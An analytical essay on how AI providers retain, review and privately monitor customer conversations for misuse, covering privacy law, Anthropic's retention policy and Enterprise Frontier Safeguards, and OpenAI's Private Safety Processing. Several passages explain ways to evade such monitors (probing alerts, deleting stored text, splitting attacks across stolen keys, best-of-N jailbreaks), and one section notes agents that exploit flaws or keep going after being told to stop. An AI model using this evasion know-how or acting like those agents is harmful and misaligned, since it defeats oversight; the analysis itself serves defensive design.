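Special categories of data are the hardest to handle, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, faith and marriages. A user might explicitly consent to a provider handling details of her own illness, but she can't consent for a sister she mentions. The provider can't skip such conversations, because it has to scan them to learn what they contain. Article 9 has an exception for substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for it.

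Adding a person who approves every high score may not satisfy Article 22 either. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. It held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. A reviewer who confirms each ban without opening the log relies on the classifier's score much as the bank relies on SCHUFA's. Even when the law allows an automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has agreed, that person can still demand a human review. So Article 22 favours human review of severe responses, even though minimisation favours keeping as little data as possible for that review.

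Regulators have applied these rules mainly to how chatbots are trained. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly because it saw no lawful basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, issued an opinion accepting that legitimate interests can justify developing and using an AI model if the company passes necessity and balancing tests. Neither settles how long a provider may keep a business customer's prompts to look for attacks, or what legal role the provider has when it does so.

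### American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so the rules for reviewing a log depend on the kind of data it contains.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital or insurer share patients' medical data with a supplier only under a business associate agreement. This contract limits what the supplier may do with the data and requires it to protect them. It can let the supplier store the data, and even let its staff read them, so HIPAA doesn't require zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic publishes a separate list of the configurations in which customers with such an agreement can use its covered models. A hospital that switches to a new model without checking that list may send records to a service its agreement doesn't include.

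The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of what they store, with exceptions for consent, for protecting the company's own rights or property, and for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The act restricts disclosure to others but places few limits on what the company's own employees may read. Congress had in mind services that carry messages between people, and it is unsettled whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a communication under the act. The question matters to a provider that wants to warn another company about an attack.

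Federal law is much clearer about child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A provider that learns of apparent CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and since 2024 it has had to preserve the contents of the report for a year. The law doesn't require providers to search for CSAM, but many do. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic counted 12,614 reports from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, and 2,018 from a classifier meant to detect material not yet on any list. A match with a known image needs little interpretation, so human review is more useful for what the classifier flags.

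Because of this duty, no provider can honestly promise that it will never keep anything. OpenAI tells ZDR customers that its staff can't see their conversations, with an exception for federal law. Anthropic's reason codes for preserving content include evidence for a child safety report.

### Professional secrets

Lawyers, doctors and bankers often have stricter duties than privacy law imposes. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (2026), the lawyer Richard Lutkus cites the American Bar Association's rule on competence, which requires lawyers to understand the risks of the technology they use. He reads this to mean that a lawyer who gives privileged documents to a model must know whether its provider keeps them, and can't rely on last year's contract terms.

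Storage can also affect legal privilege. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged. One of his reasons was that Anthropic's consumer terms allowed the company to collect conversations and disclose them to the authorities. The defendant had used the consumer product without instructions from his lawyer, so the ruling doesn't settle whether privilege would hold for a law firm with a confidential business contract. But it does show that a log review clause written for safety reasons can affect whether prosecutors get to read a document.

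Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many large customers, while negotiating over retention, accepted that a human reviewer adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, but objected that the reviewer would work for Anthropic. Banks hold information that could move share prices, law firms hold privileged papers, and drug companies hold safety reports. These companies already employ people with the training and clearance to see such material.

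### What three providers promise

Consumers have the weakest protection. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* compares the main chatbots and finds that every company allows some human review, even on paid personal plans. The Indian newspaper Business Standard compares the same three providers' business terms. The table combines both comparisons with information from Anthropic's own pages.

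| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Trains on chats unless the user opts out; removes deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons | Lets users control training; may still use flagged chats to improve safety systems | Keeps chats that people have reviewed for up to three years, even if the user deletes them |
| Ordinary business customers | No training unless the customer opts in | No training without explicit permission; keeps traffic on covered models for at least 30 days | No training without permission; may log prompts to look for abuse |
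| ZDR customers | Keeps no prompts or responses after processing; staff can't review them | Available on other models; on Fable, only for eligible customers and for a limited time | Available if the customer configures the service correctly |

When a user deletes a consumer chat, Google removes it unless a reviewer has seen it, in which case Google can keep it for three years. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a person who has described a rare illness and her employer may still be recognisable. Even if a user turns off the activity setting, Google keeps chats for up to 72 hours.

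"Private" modes are similar. OpenAI generally deletes Temporary Chats after 30 days and may review them for abuse, and Anthropic keeps Incognito Chats for about 30 days. When a user deletes an ordinary Claude conversation, it disappears from their history immediately but can remain on Anthropic's systems for up to 30 days, according to a clause archived by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

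For businesses, zero data retention (ZDR) depends on the product features they use as well as on the contract. If a Google customer connects the model to Google Search, Google can store some derived queries for up to three days. Connecting it to Google Maps can lead Google to store prompts and outputs for 30 days, so a developer who adds Maps could end zero retention even if the company has signed every privacy agreement Google offers. Google also caches data in memory for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns this off.

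### Anthropic's thirty days

Until June 2026, a business that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR) with Anthropic could expect it to cover each new model. That changed on 9 June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days, whether the customer bought access directly or through another company's cloud. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned clients that the rule overrode their existing ZDR agreements for this traffic and that they could not opt out.

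The change affected fewer customers than the reaction might suggest. Anthropic already stored consumers' chats, and most businesses had never had ZDR. Those that had it could keep it for older models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that an API customer could turn on retention for a single workspace and keep ZDR for the rest. On Microsoft Foundry, this required a separate Azure subscription. Lutkus wrote that the data would be stored on Anthropic's servers, but data from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud stays in those companies' systems.

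Anthropic's first reason is that some attacks consist of many requests, as in best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Its second is that larger operations, such as espionage by a state or extortion with stolen data, may become visible only when a classifier examines many requests together. Forrester lists two further purposes, finding new jailbreaks and reducing false positives. A provider that can reread what its classifier wrongly flagged can correct the classifier, so that customers are interrupted less often.

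Anthropic also promised not to use the data to train new Claude models or for anything unrelated to safety. That wording seems to allow it to train a safety classifier on the data. Forrester noticed that the 30 days matched a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and called safety monitoring and possible government visibility "adjacent". The match is not evidence that Anthropic shares the logs.

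### Who may read, and what stays longer

The rules on access became looser after the launch, at least as written. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* (2026), a Hacker News post by lebovic, preserves a copy of Anthropic's original page, which can be compared with the October version.

| | 9 June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read | After a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Only through a controlled path, with a flag for potential harm as one example |
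| Who may read | A small set of approved reviewers | The same |
| Reviewers' tools | Prevent exporting, copying and downloading | Not mentioned |
| What stays after 30 days | Data in a safety investigation, or that the law requires Anthropic to keep | Data that automated systems have flagged, or that the law requires Anthropic to keep |

In both versions, a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic may still prevent copying without saying so, and the later text may describe the old practice more accurately. But customers can hold the company only to what it has written, and the October wording allows more than the earlier version did.

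The last row is the most important change, and Anthropic had already made it by July. A high score is enough to trigger a flag, but somebody has to decide that a case deserves an investigation. *Covered Models*, updated in November, still limits the exception to safety investigations and legal duties, so the company's two pages are inconsistent. A customer negotiating a contract should ask which page applies.

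According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years. The hypothetical provider from the earlier examples flags 5,009 exchanges a day, of which nine are catastrophic. If it kept every flagged exchange for two years, it would hold about 3.7 million, and all but about 6,600 would be harmless. The harmless ones would come disproportionately from virologists and security testers, because the classifier tends to flag their work. If the provider deleted each harmless exchange once a reviewer had cleared it, it would hold only the real cases and the exchanges awaiting review.

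In the discussion that lebovic started, one user pointed out that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days in "almost all cases", which sets a minimum retention period but no maximum. The user added that "all traffic" from a coding agent amounts to a company's entire codebase.

### The customers who stayed away

Security chiefs at the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe endorsed the policy on Anthropic's page when it appeared. DeepLearning.AI's article reports that many other businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation had no patients or clients to protect, but it tests AI models on secret puzzles. It chose not to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions. ARC Prize considered any copy outside its control a risk, however few people could read it.

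In its risk report of 14 August, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that it might hurt the company's business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential. OpenAI instead reaffirmed ZDR for its most capable models on 19 August and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that is supposed to detect misuse across related requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff.

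On 1 September, Anthropic partly relaxed its retention requirement. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, and offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from businesses and names Microsoft among those that had reacted to the rule. The headline overstates the change, because thirty-day retention remained the default and Anthropic applied the same policy to Fable 5.2 when it released that model in November. The temporary ZDR covers customers' own internal business applications on the Fable models, not Mythos, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

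This seems hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had written two weeks before. If retention was essential in August, it is hard to see why the company could do without it for some of its largest customers before the replacement existed. One answer is that an established bank is unlikely to use Fable for an attack and has its own security staff. That addresses misuse by the bank itself, but Anthropic says it also wants to detect thieves who steal a customer's credentials. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic judged losing those customers to be worse than a few months of weaker detection. That may have been a reasonable decision, but it implies that keeping customers can outweigh the benefit of retention.

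### Does the security argument hold?

Some of Anthropic's examples support storing text better than others. In best-of-N jailbreaking, each attempt may have only a 1% chance of success, but 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success if they were independent. A reviewer who sees 300 nearly identical attempts together can't mistake the attack, though a single failed attempt would look unremarkable. However, an attacker can send all 300 within an hour, so this example justifies keeping text for a day but not for a month.

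Slow campaigns justify a longer window. If an attacker takes one step a week for ten weeks, a one-day window contains at most one step, while a 30-day window contains up to five, which may be enough to reveal the plan. A patient attacker could spread the steps out further, but that slows the attack, and any step that triggers a flag may be stored for longer than 30 days.

Customers have their own reason to want their data retained, which is the risk of stolen credentials. Someone who steals a company's API key can use the model against that company's systems, staff or customers, and each request comes from a legitimate account. According to rud.is' summary of the risk report, Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across many requests over time. This is the most direct evidence for the policy, but it comes from the company that wants to store the data, and the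 summary gives no detail beyond "several".

No comparable evidence exists yet for the models that the rule covers. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) presented cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Fable's stronger safeguards may have driven attackers to other models, or Anthropic may have left out cases involving Fable, since the report covers only a selection. Nobody outside the company can therefore say whether retention on Fable has uncovered anything.

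However, stored text can be stolen. The hypothetical provider would have about 300 million exchanges in storage at any time, while a provider with ZDR would have none. Rules about which employees may read those exchanges don't constrain a thief. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that nobody reached customer data but that the access had been open for several weeks. The incident shows that an access control can fail for that long without the provider noticing.

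Courts can also compel a provider to hand over stored text. In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI had to keep collecting these logs until late September. Users who had deleted chats expecting them to be gone in 30 days had no say, and most had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

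OpenAI said that the preservation order did not affect ZDR customers, because it had never kept their data. A judge can suspend a 30-day deletion limit but can't preserve logs that the provider never stored, so a provider shouldn't describe the limit to customers as a guarantee. Storing logs for 30 days can still be reasonable, since orders that sweeping are rare and the attacks are real. If the logs were moved to a customer's own servers, the provider would no longer hold them, but according to DeepLearning.AI's article, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a court could still obtain them in a suit against the AI company.

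## Monitoring when the provider may not read the content

In Grosse's first sketch for Anthropic, if a session is flagged but the developer has promised not to read it, the developer ends the session and contacts the user to work out how to proceed safely. Asking the user makes sense because Grosse was concerned with misbehaviour by the model, and the user still has the conversation and knows what the model was supposed to be doing.

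Asking is much less useful when the user is the suspect. Suppose an innocent user answers "false alarm" 95% of the time and a guilty one always does. That answer multiplies the odds of guilt by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so the provider learns almost nothing. The hypothetical provider from the earlier examples would also have to send about 5,000 such messages a day, all but nine of them about harmless exchanges. Many API sessions also have no person there to reply.

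In 2024, Grosse thought it was unclear whether any analysis could protect privacy and still be effective. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built systems in which software, rather than the provider's employees, reads customers' stored conversations. The four basic techniques for doing this differ in what they hide and from whom.

### Scores, summaries and protected hardware

The simplest technique is to score the text in memory while the model processes it, then discard the text. Chat software usually sends the whole conversation again with every new message, so a classifier can read the session so far even if the provider has stored nothing. When the user opens a new session, the classifier can't link it to the earlier one. Discarding may also take a while, since prompt caching can leave encrypted intermediate results on a machine for up to 24 hours, according to OpenAI's developer documentation.

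A provider can also discard the text and keep only its classifier scores. At four bytes per score, a month of the hypothetical provider's traffic (300 million exchanges) would take up 1.2 gigabytes. Stored scores would reveal someone who sends 300 variations of a forbidden request, because that person would accumulate many scores just below the threshold, but they would not reveal a plan made of harmless-looking steps.

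Categories can help detect a plan spread across sessions. Three sessions labelled "software weaknesses", "remote access" and "evading security tools" look suspicious together. But detailed categories also reveal private information, even when the record quotes nothing, as in "HIV treatment, divorce, bankruptcy". Embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to compare texts by meaning, can reveal even more. In 2023, researchers at Cornell University reconstructed many short texts word for word from their embeddings. Some record is still unavoidable because, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

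To produce aggregated summaries, a model summarises each conversation without names, groups similar summaries and describes each group. Employees read only the descriptions, and the system drops groups that are too small to protect the people in them. Anthropic presented such a tool, Clio, in 2024 and reported that it had exposed a network of accounts producing spam, although the individual conversations looked unremarkable. Aggregated summaries are good for discovering common kinds of misuse but poor for finding ten catastrophic exchanges among ten million, because the minimum group size would probably hide them.

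The last technique, confidential computing, uses protected hardware. The processor sets aside an isolated area of memory and encrypts it, so that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read it. The customer checks what is running there through remote attestation:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip.
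3. The customer's software compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version.
4. If they match, the customer's software releases the key to the data.

OpenAI is testing a method called Private Inference. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, it is meant to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its model is processing them. In late November 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT described the test as a closed alpha and compared the method to Apple's for Siri requests in the cloud.

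Attestation proves which program is running, but somebody still has to establish what that program does. If the provider published its classifier, attackers could practise on their own copy. It could instead let an outside auditor inspect the classifier in confidence and publish only the fingerprint. Every update changes the fingerprint, so a customer that insists on approving each version may be running an outdated classifier against newer attacks. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges of these designs.

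Attackers can also break the hardware's protections. In 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments using inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, and the server's operator has that access.

| Technique | What the provider's staff can see | What the provider's software can read | What a later thief or court could find |
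|---|---|---|---|
| Score in memory, then discard | Flags | All the text, briefly | Almost nothing |
| Keep scores or categories | Labels for each exchange | All the text, briefly | The labels |
| Aggregated summaries | Descriptions of groups | All the text, from storage | The text until its deletion, then the descriptions |
| Protected hardware | Whatever the approved program sends out | Only the approved program reads the text | Encrypted text, if the system stores any |

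In every row some program reads the text, so a customer also needs to know what that program can send out. If an alert consists of one of eight categories and one of four grades of severity, there are 32 possible alerts, and each carries at most five bits, about enough to spell one letter. A program written to leak a 12-letter password would need to send 12 of these alerts, which somebody ought to notice, but it would need only one if alerts included a free-text explanation.

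### Where the text goes

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September.

Under EFS, a conversation takes this route:

1. The model answers the request while the usual real-time classifiers score the exchange.
2. The platform moves the text to cloud storage that the customer controls and deletes its temporary copies.
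3. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the stored text for patterns such as a hacking campaign or signs of stolen credentials.
4. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer, and Anthropic gets an alert.
5. The customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic.

A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Its contents include the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the scans are occasional and last 15 minutes. How soon they catch an attack depends on how often they run, and little on how long each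 one lasts.

PSP follows a similar route, with one explicit difference in who may act.

| | OpenAI's PSP with zero data retention | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The customer's | The customer's, on Amazon S3 or Google Cloud |
| Encryption keys | The customer controls access | The customer holds them |
| Scanning software | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software; Amazon or Google runs it on their own platforms |
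| Customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case |
| Provider receives | Category and severity | An alert and monitoring metadata |
| Who reads flagged text | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |
| Who can punish | OpenAI may act on the signal; the customer deals with its own staff | The customer decides how to respond; Anthropic's usage policy still applies |

Zero data retention (ZDR) can now require customers to store the text themselves. For the covered models, Anthropic requires customers to keep it in their own account for 30 days. OpenAI also requires customer-controlled storage for ZDR with PSP, according to its documentation. A law firm whose conversations previously disappeared after processing now has to store them where a thief or an opponent in a lawsuit might look for them.

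### What was running by December

Anthropic opened a beta of EFS to eligible customers on 23 November, as Kovacs (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had already evaluated it in private testing. The beta covers Anthropic's own developer platform, that platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Anthropic had promised support for Microsoft Foundry but not yet added it. In September, it had also promised support for Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, but the published lists for the beta include neither.

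PSP's rollout began in September, according to iXBT. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month. By late November, its developer documentation referred customers to an appendix of that paper, so it had evidently been released, at least to customers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, PSP does not cover personal ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention.

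The August preview also mentioned an option, still in development, in which OpenAI would store the text but the customer would control the encryption keys. The November documentation describes a similar option, Private Retention with PSP. OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. The documentation doesn't specify who holds the keys. Customers have reason to ask, because if OpenAI holds them, it could decrypt the content, and customers would be relying on its promise not to read it.

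The same documentation gives OpenAI two powers that the August announcement didn't mention. OpenAI may make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer and move that customer to Private Retention. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead impose Safety Retention, which lets its staff read content that the classifiers flag. It must notify the customer in writing before doing either. These powers are sensible for a provider that suspects an attack, but they mean that a customer keeps zero retention only as long as OpenAI trusts it.

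Images that may show child sexual abuse are another exception, because OpenAI keeps them for manual review even under zero retention.

### "Our staff cannot see it" and "our systems cannot see it"

A company can truthfully promise that its employees can't read a conversation even if its software reads all of it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes this distinction and notes that scanning software has to decrypt the data wherever they are stored. PSP and EFS both leave the text readable to the monitoring system, which could not work otherwise.

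For many customers, a promise that the provider's staff will not read their content is enough. It prevents a curious employee from opening a merger plan, and it means that only the customer's own cleared reviewers handle privileged papers. It gives less protection against an intruder, who may be able to read whatever the scanning software can read. If one system can unlock the storage of a hundred banks, an intruder who takes it over can get into all of that storage without breaking into each bank separately.

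The arrangement also depends on who can change the software. A faulty update could put a fragment of a prompt into an alert, and someone could deliberately use an update to weaken the restrictions. The customer can withdraw its key, but this would also stop the monitoring, and the customer would presumably lose access to the model soon after. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the scanner and the data stay within its environment. Customers there rely on Amazon or Google to run the scanner properly, which may bother them less if those companies already store their other files.

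Private Inference could eventually support the stronger claim that OpenAI's ordinary systems can't read the text. The model and the monitor would both have to run inside protected hardware, and customers would need to trust the approved programs and the chips. Gogia considers verification, rather than feasibility, the hard part of such designs. As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Customers can do a little checking themselves because their storage logs should record when the scanner opened the data, but the logs can't record what it did with the text afterwards.

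### Stolen credentials and rogue employees

Sending flags to the customer works best when someone has stolen the customer's access key, because the customer is then the victim and wants the attack to stop. Its security team can check whether the employee who owns the key was on holiday, and then replace the key. The provider would find both much harder, even with the full log.

One weakness is that a thief who also controls the customer's cloud account could delete the stored conversations, and perhaps the Safety Cases too. The customer can make this harder by keeping the monitoring data in a separate account and blocking changes to it for 30 days. The other weakness is that an attack can be spread across several customers. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against about 50 organisations in which agents kept stolen credentials between sessions. If an attacker runs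 one step through each of ten keys stolen from different customers, each customer's storage contains only one step. A provider with all the logs in one place could connect them. OpenAI names coordination across accounts as one of the risks PSP addresses, but neither company's announcement explains whether its system can compare text from different customers.

Sending flags to the customer also helps when a single employee misuses the model. Suppose an accountant at a company with 20,000 staff uses it to plan a fraud. The company can identify her, compare the conversation with its payment records and suspend only her. The provider may know only the company's account, and suspending it would also cut off the other 19,999 staff.

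This fails if the rogue employee handles the alerts. A customer should therefore send alerts to at least two people in different departments and prevent storage administrators from closing cases. Software companies that resell access to a model face a similar problem on a larger scale, because the people misusing the model are their own customers. They usually know who those customers are and can be the first to enforce the provider's rules.

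### An agent that exceeds its authority

EFS can also flag agents that go beyond what their users intended, such as by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after the user tells it to stop. In these cases the customer is the likely victim, as in Grosse's fallback, and is best placed to judge what the agent was allowed to do.

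But a periodic scan of stored text comes too late to stop a single destructive command. It is better suited to detecting damage that builds up over days.

The provider needs more information about this case than the customer does, because the same fault may affect other sessions. An alert's category and severity are not enough to trace the fault. Ten severe alerts from ten companies could come from one fault in the model or from ten badly written sets of instructions, and the provider has to see some transcripts to find out which.

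Fortunately it doesn't need all of them. If each affected customer has a 20% chance of sharing its transcript, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

The provider could not explain a fault that appears only once, at a bank that shares nothing. Grosse's rule of withdrawing a model after a handful of serious cases is hard to apply here, because the provider can count alerts but may be unable to confirm them.

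### When the customer is the wrongdoer

If the customer is planning the attack, a flag that goes only to the customer warns the suspect, and nobody else can act on it. When Anthropic announced EFS, it described flags that went directly to the customer, whose people would "take it from there". The November beta is better designed for this case because Anthropic also gets an alert, as Turow confirmed to Metz. OpenAI's preview included a signal to OpenAI from the start, and the company said it could use this signal to decide whether enforcement was necessary.

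The provider can therefore act, but on weak evidence. Suppose one in 10,000 eligible customers is planning an attack, the system has a 90% chance of flagging such a customer, and the provider wants to be at least 50% sure before it suspends anyone (all three figures are invented). To suspend customers on a flag alone, the provider would need a system that falsely flags at most about one in 11,000 innocent customers. A large bank that employs its own hackers to test its defences will probably trigger alerts regularly, so a single signal can't justify cutting it off.

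A provider can combine the alert with other information that doesn't require reading prompts, such as payment details, network addresses, the volume of requests and the number that real-time classifiers have blocked. It also checks who its customers are before granting zero retention. This vetting is important because it should exclude newly created shell companies, but it doesn't help when an established company changes its purpose.

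A malicious customer can also use Safety Cases to learn how to avoid detection. Each case identifies the transcripts that triggered it, so the customer could vary its requests until the cases stop. But each case also alerts Anthropic, so this is riskier than probing a classifier whose results only the attacker sees.

A customer who controls the storage could also try to delete or alter incriminating text before the next scan, and neither company's announcement mentions a defence against this. The provider could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of every exchange, which would let the scanner detect missing or altered text without letting the provider reconstruct it. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints for a month of the hypothetical provider's traffic would take up 9.6 gigabytes. The provider should add a secret random number to each exchange before computing its fingerprint, because otherwise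 someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the fingerprint.

OpenAI's Safety Retention seems designed for a suspected customer, but OpenAI must notify the customer before retention begins. A guilty customer would then stop or move to another provider, which would end its use of this model, but the evidence may be lost. For the most serious alerts, a provider could reserve the right to wait a day before sending the customer its copy of the alert, while it examines the information it already has. If credentials are stolen, it should notify the customer immediately, because every hour of delay helps the thief. A delay is easier to justify for weapons work, where the account holder is more likely to be responsible.

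None of these measures gives the provider everything it would learn from reading the log. If it suspects a customer who refuses to share the text, it must decide whether to end the service based only on a category and a severity. It should end the service if it has a credible suspicion of weapons work. The contract should allow termination on this basis and let the customer appeal by showing the text to an independent reviewer.

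### Measuring errors without seeing them

A provider that can't read flagged content can't directly measure its classifier's precision or collect the classifier's mistakes for training. Anthropic promises not to train models or classifiers on data under EFS, so it can't use even text that the scanner has already processed to improve the scanner. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details on how PSP would deal with false positives, beyond allowing customers to investigate alerts and appeal.

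The provider can still estimate recall by running its own harmful conversations in a test account, without accessing users' data. It also knows how many alerts it issues, and the number of false alerts can't exceed that total.

It might hope to work out precision from these numbers. When harm is rare, precision is approximately

1 − (false positive rate / share of exchanges flagged)

If the system flags 0.0510% of exchanges and tests on harmless text suggest a false positive rate of 0.0500%, its estimated precision is about 2%. If the true false positive rate were 0.0505%, precision would be only 1%, and at 0.0510% it would be practically zero. To measure the rate to within 0.0005 percentage points, the provider would need about 80 million exchanges that it knew to be harmless. Those exchanges would also have to resemble the private traffic, which the provider cannot check.

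Asking the customers is more practical. Under EFS, their security teams report on flagged transcripts, so Anthropic receives labels without the text. These labels may be badly biased, because customers choose which flags to report on. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flags are correct, a true precision of 5%, and customers report on 40% of the false alarms.

| Share of real cases that customers report | Reports of real misuse | Reports of false alarms | Apparent precision |
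|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 380 | 9.5% |
| 10%, perhaps out of embarrassment | 5 | 380 | 1.3% |

In the first row, 580 flags have no label. Precision would be 4% if none of them were correct and 62% if all were. A high response rate therefore matters more than a large number of reports. The provider could make reporting a condition of zero retention, with a form that takes a minute to complete. A wrongdoer would still label every flag a false alarm, so the provider should not use unverified labels to train the classifier to ignore the flagged activity.

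Some customers may agree to let the provider read a random sample of their flagged conversations. If the classifier's precision is 5%, a sample of 400 flags is enough to estimate it to within about two percentage points. But few hospitals or law firms are likely to volunteer, and a classifier that works well on a game developer's traffic may do badly on a toxicologist's. The provider could attract a wider range of customers by asking for consent to read only certain kinds of flag, or by letting customers black out names first.

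An outside auditor could cover the customers that refuse. The auditor would visit the customer, label a random sample of flagged transcripts and report only the totals. The auditor must choose the sample, because a customer with something to hide would offer harmless transcripts. Auditors from the banking industry might already have clearance to read a bank's papers. Auditors would cost far more than a form that customers fill in themselves, so a provider would have them check a small sample of customer-reported labels and use the results to correct the rest.

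The provider can also test an improved classifier without taking any text out. It runs the old and new versions over the same stored conversations and receives only the number of flags from each. The customer then labels only the conversations on which the versions disagree. If each version flags 1,000 conversations and 970 are the same, the customer has to read 60 instead of 1,030. The labels show which version makes fewer mistakes on that customer's traffic, but the comparison can't reveal harmful conversations that both versions miss. The provider also still needs examples from elsewhere to build the new version, such as the data Anthropic produced from revised rules for its biology classifier.
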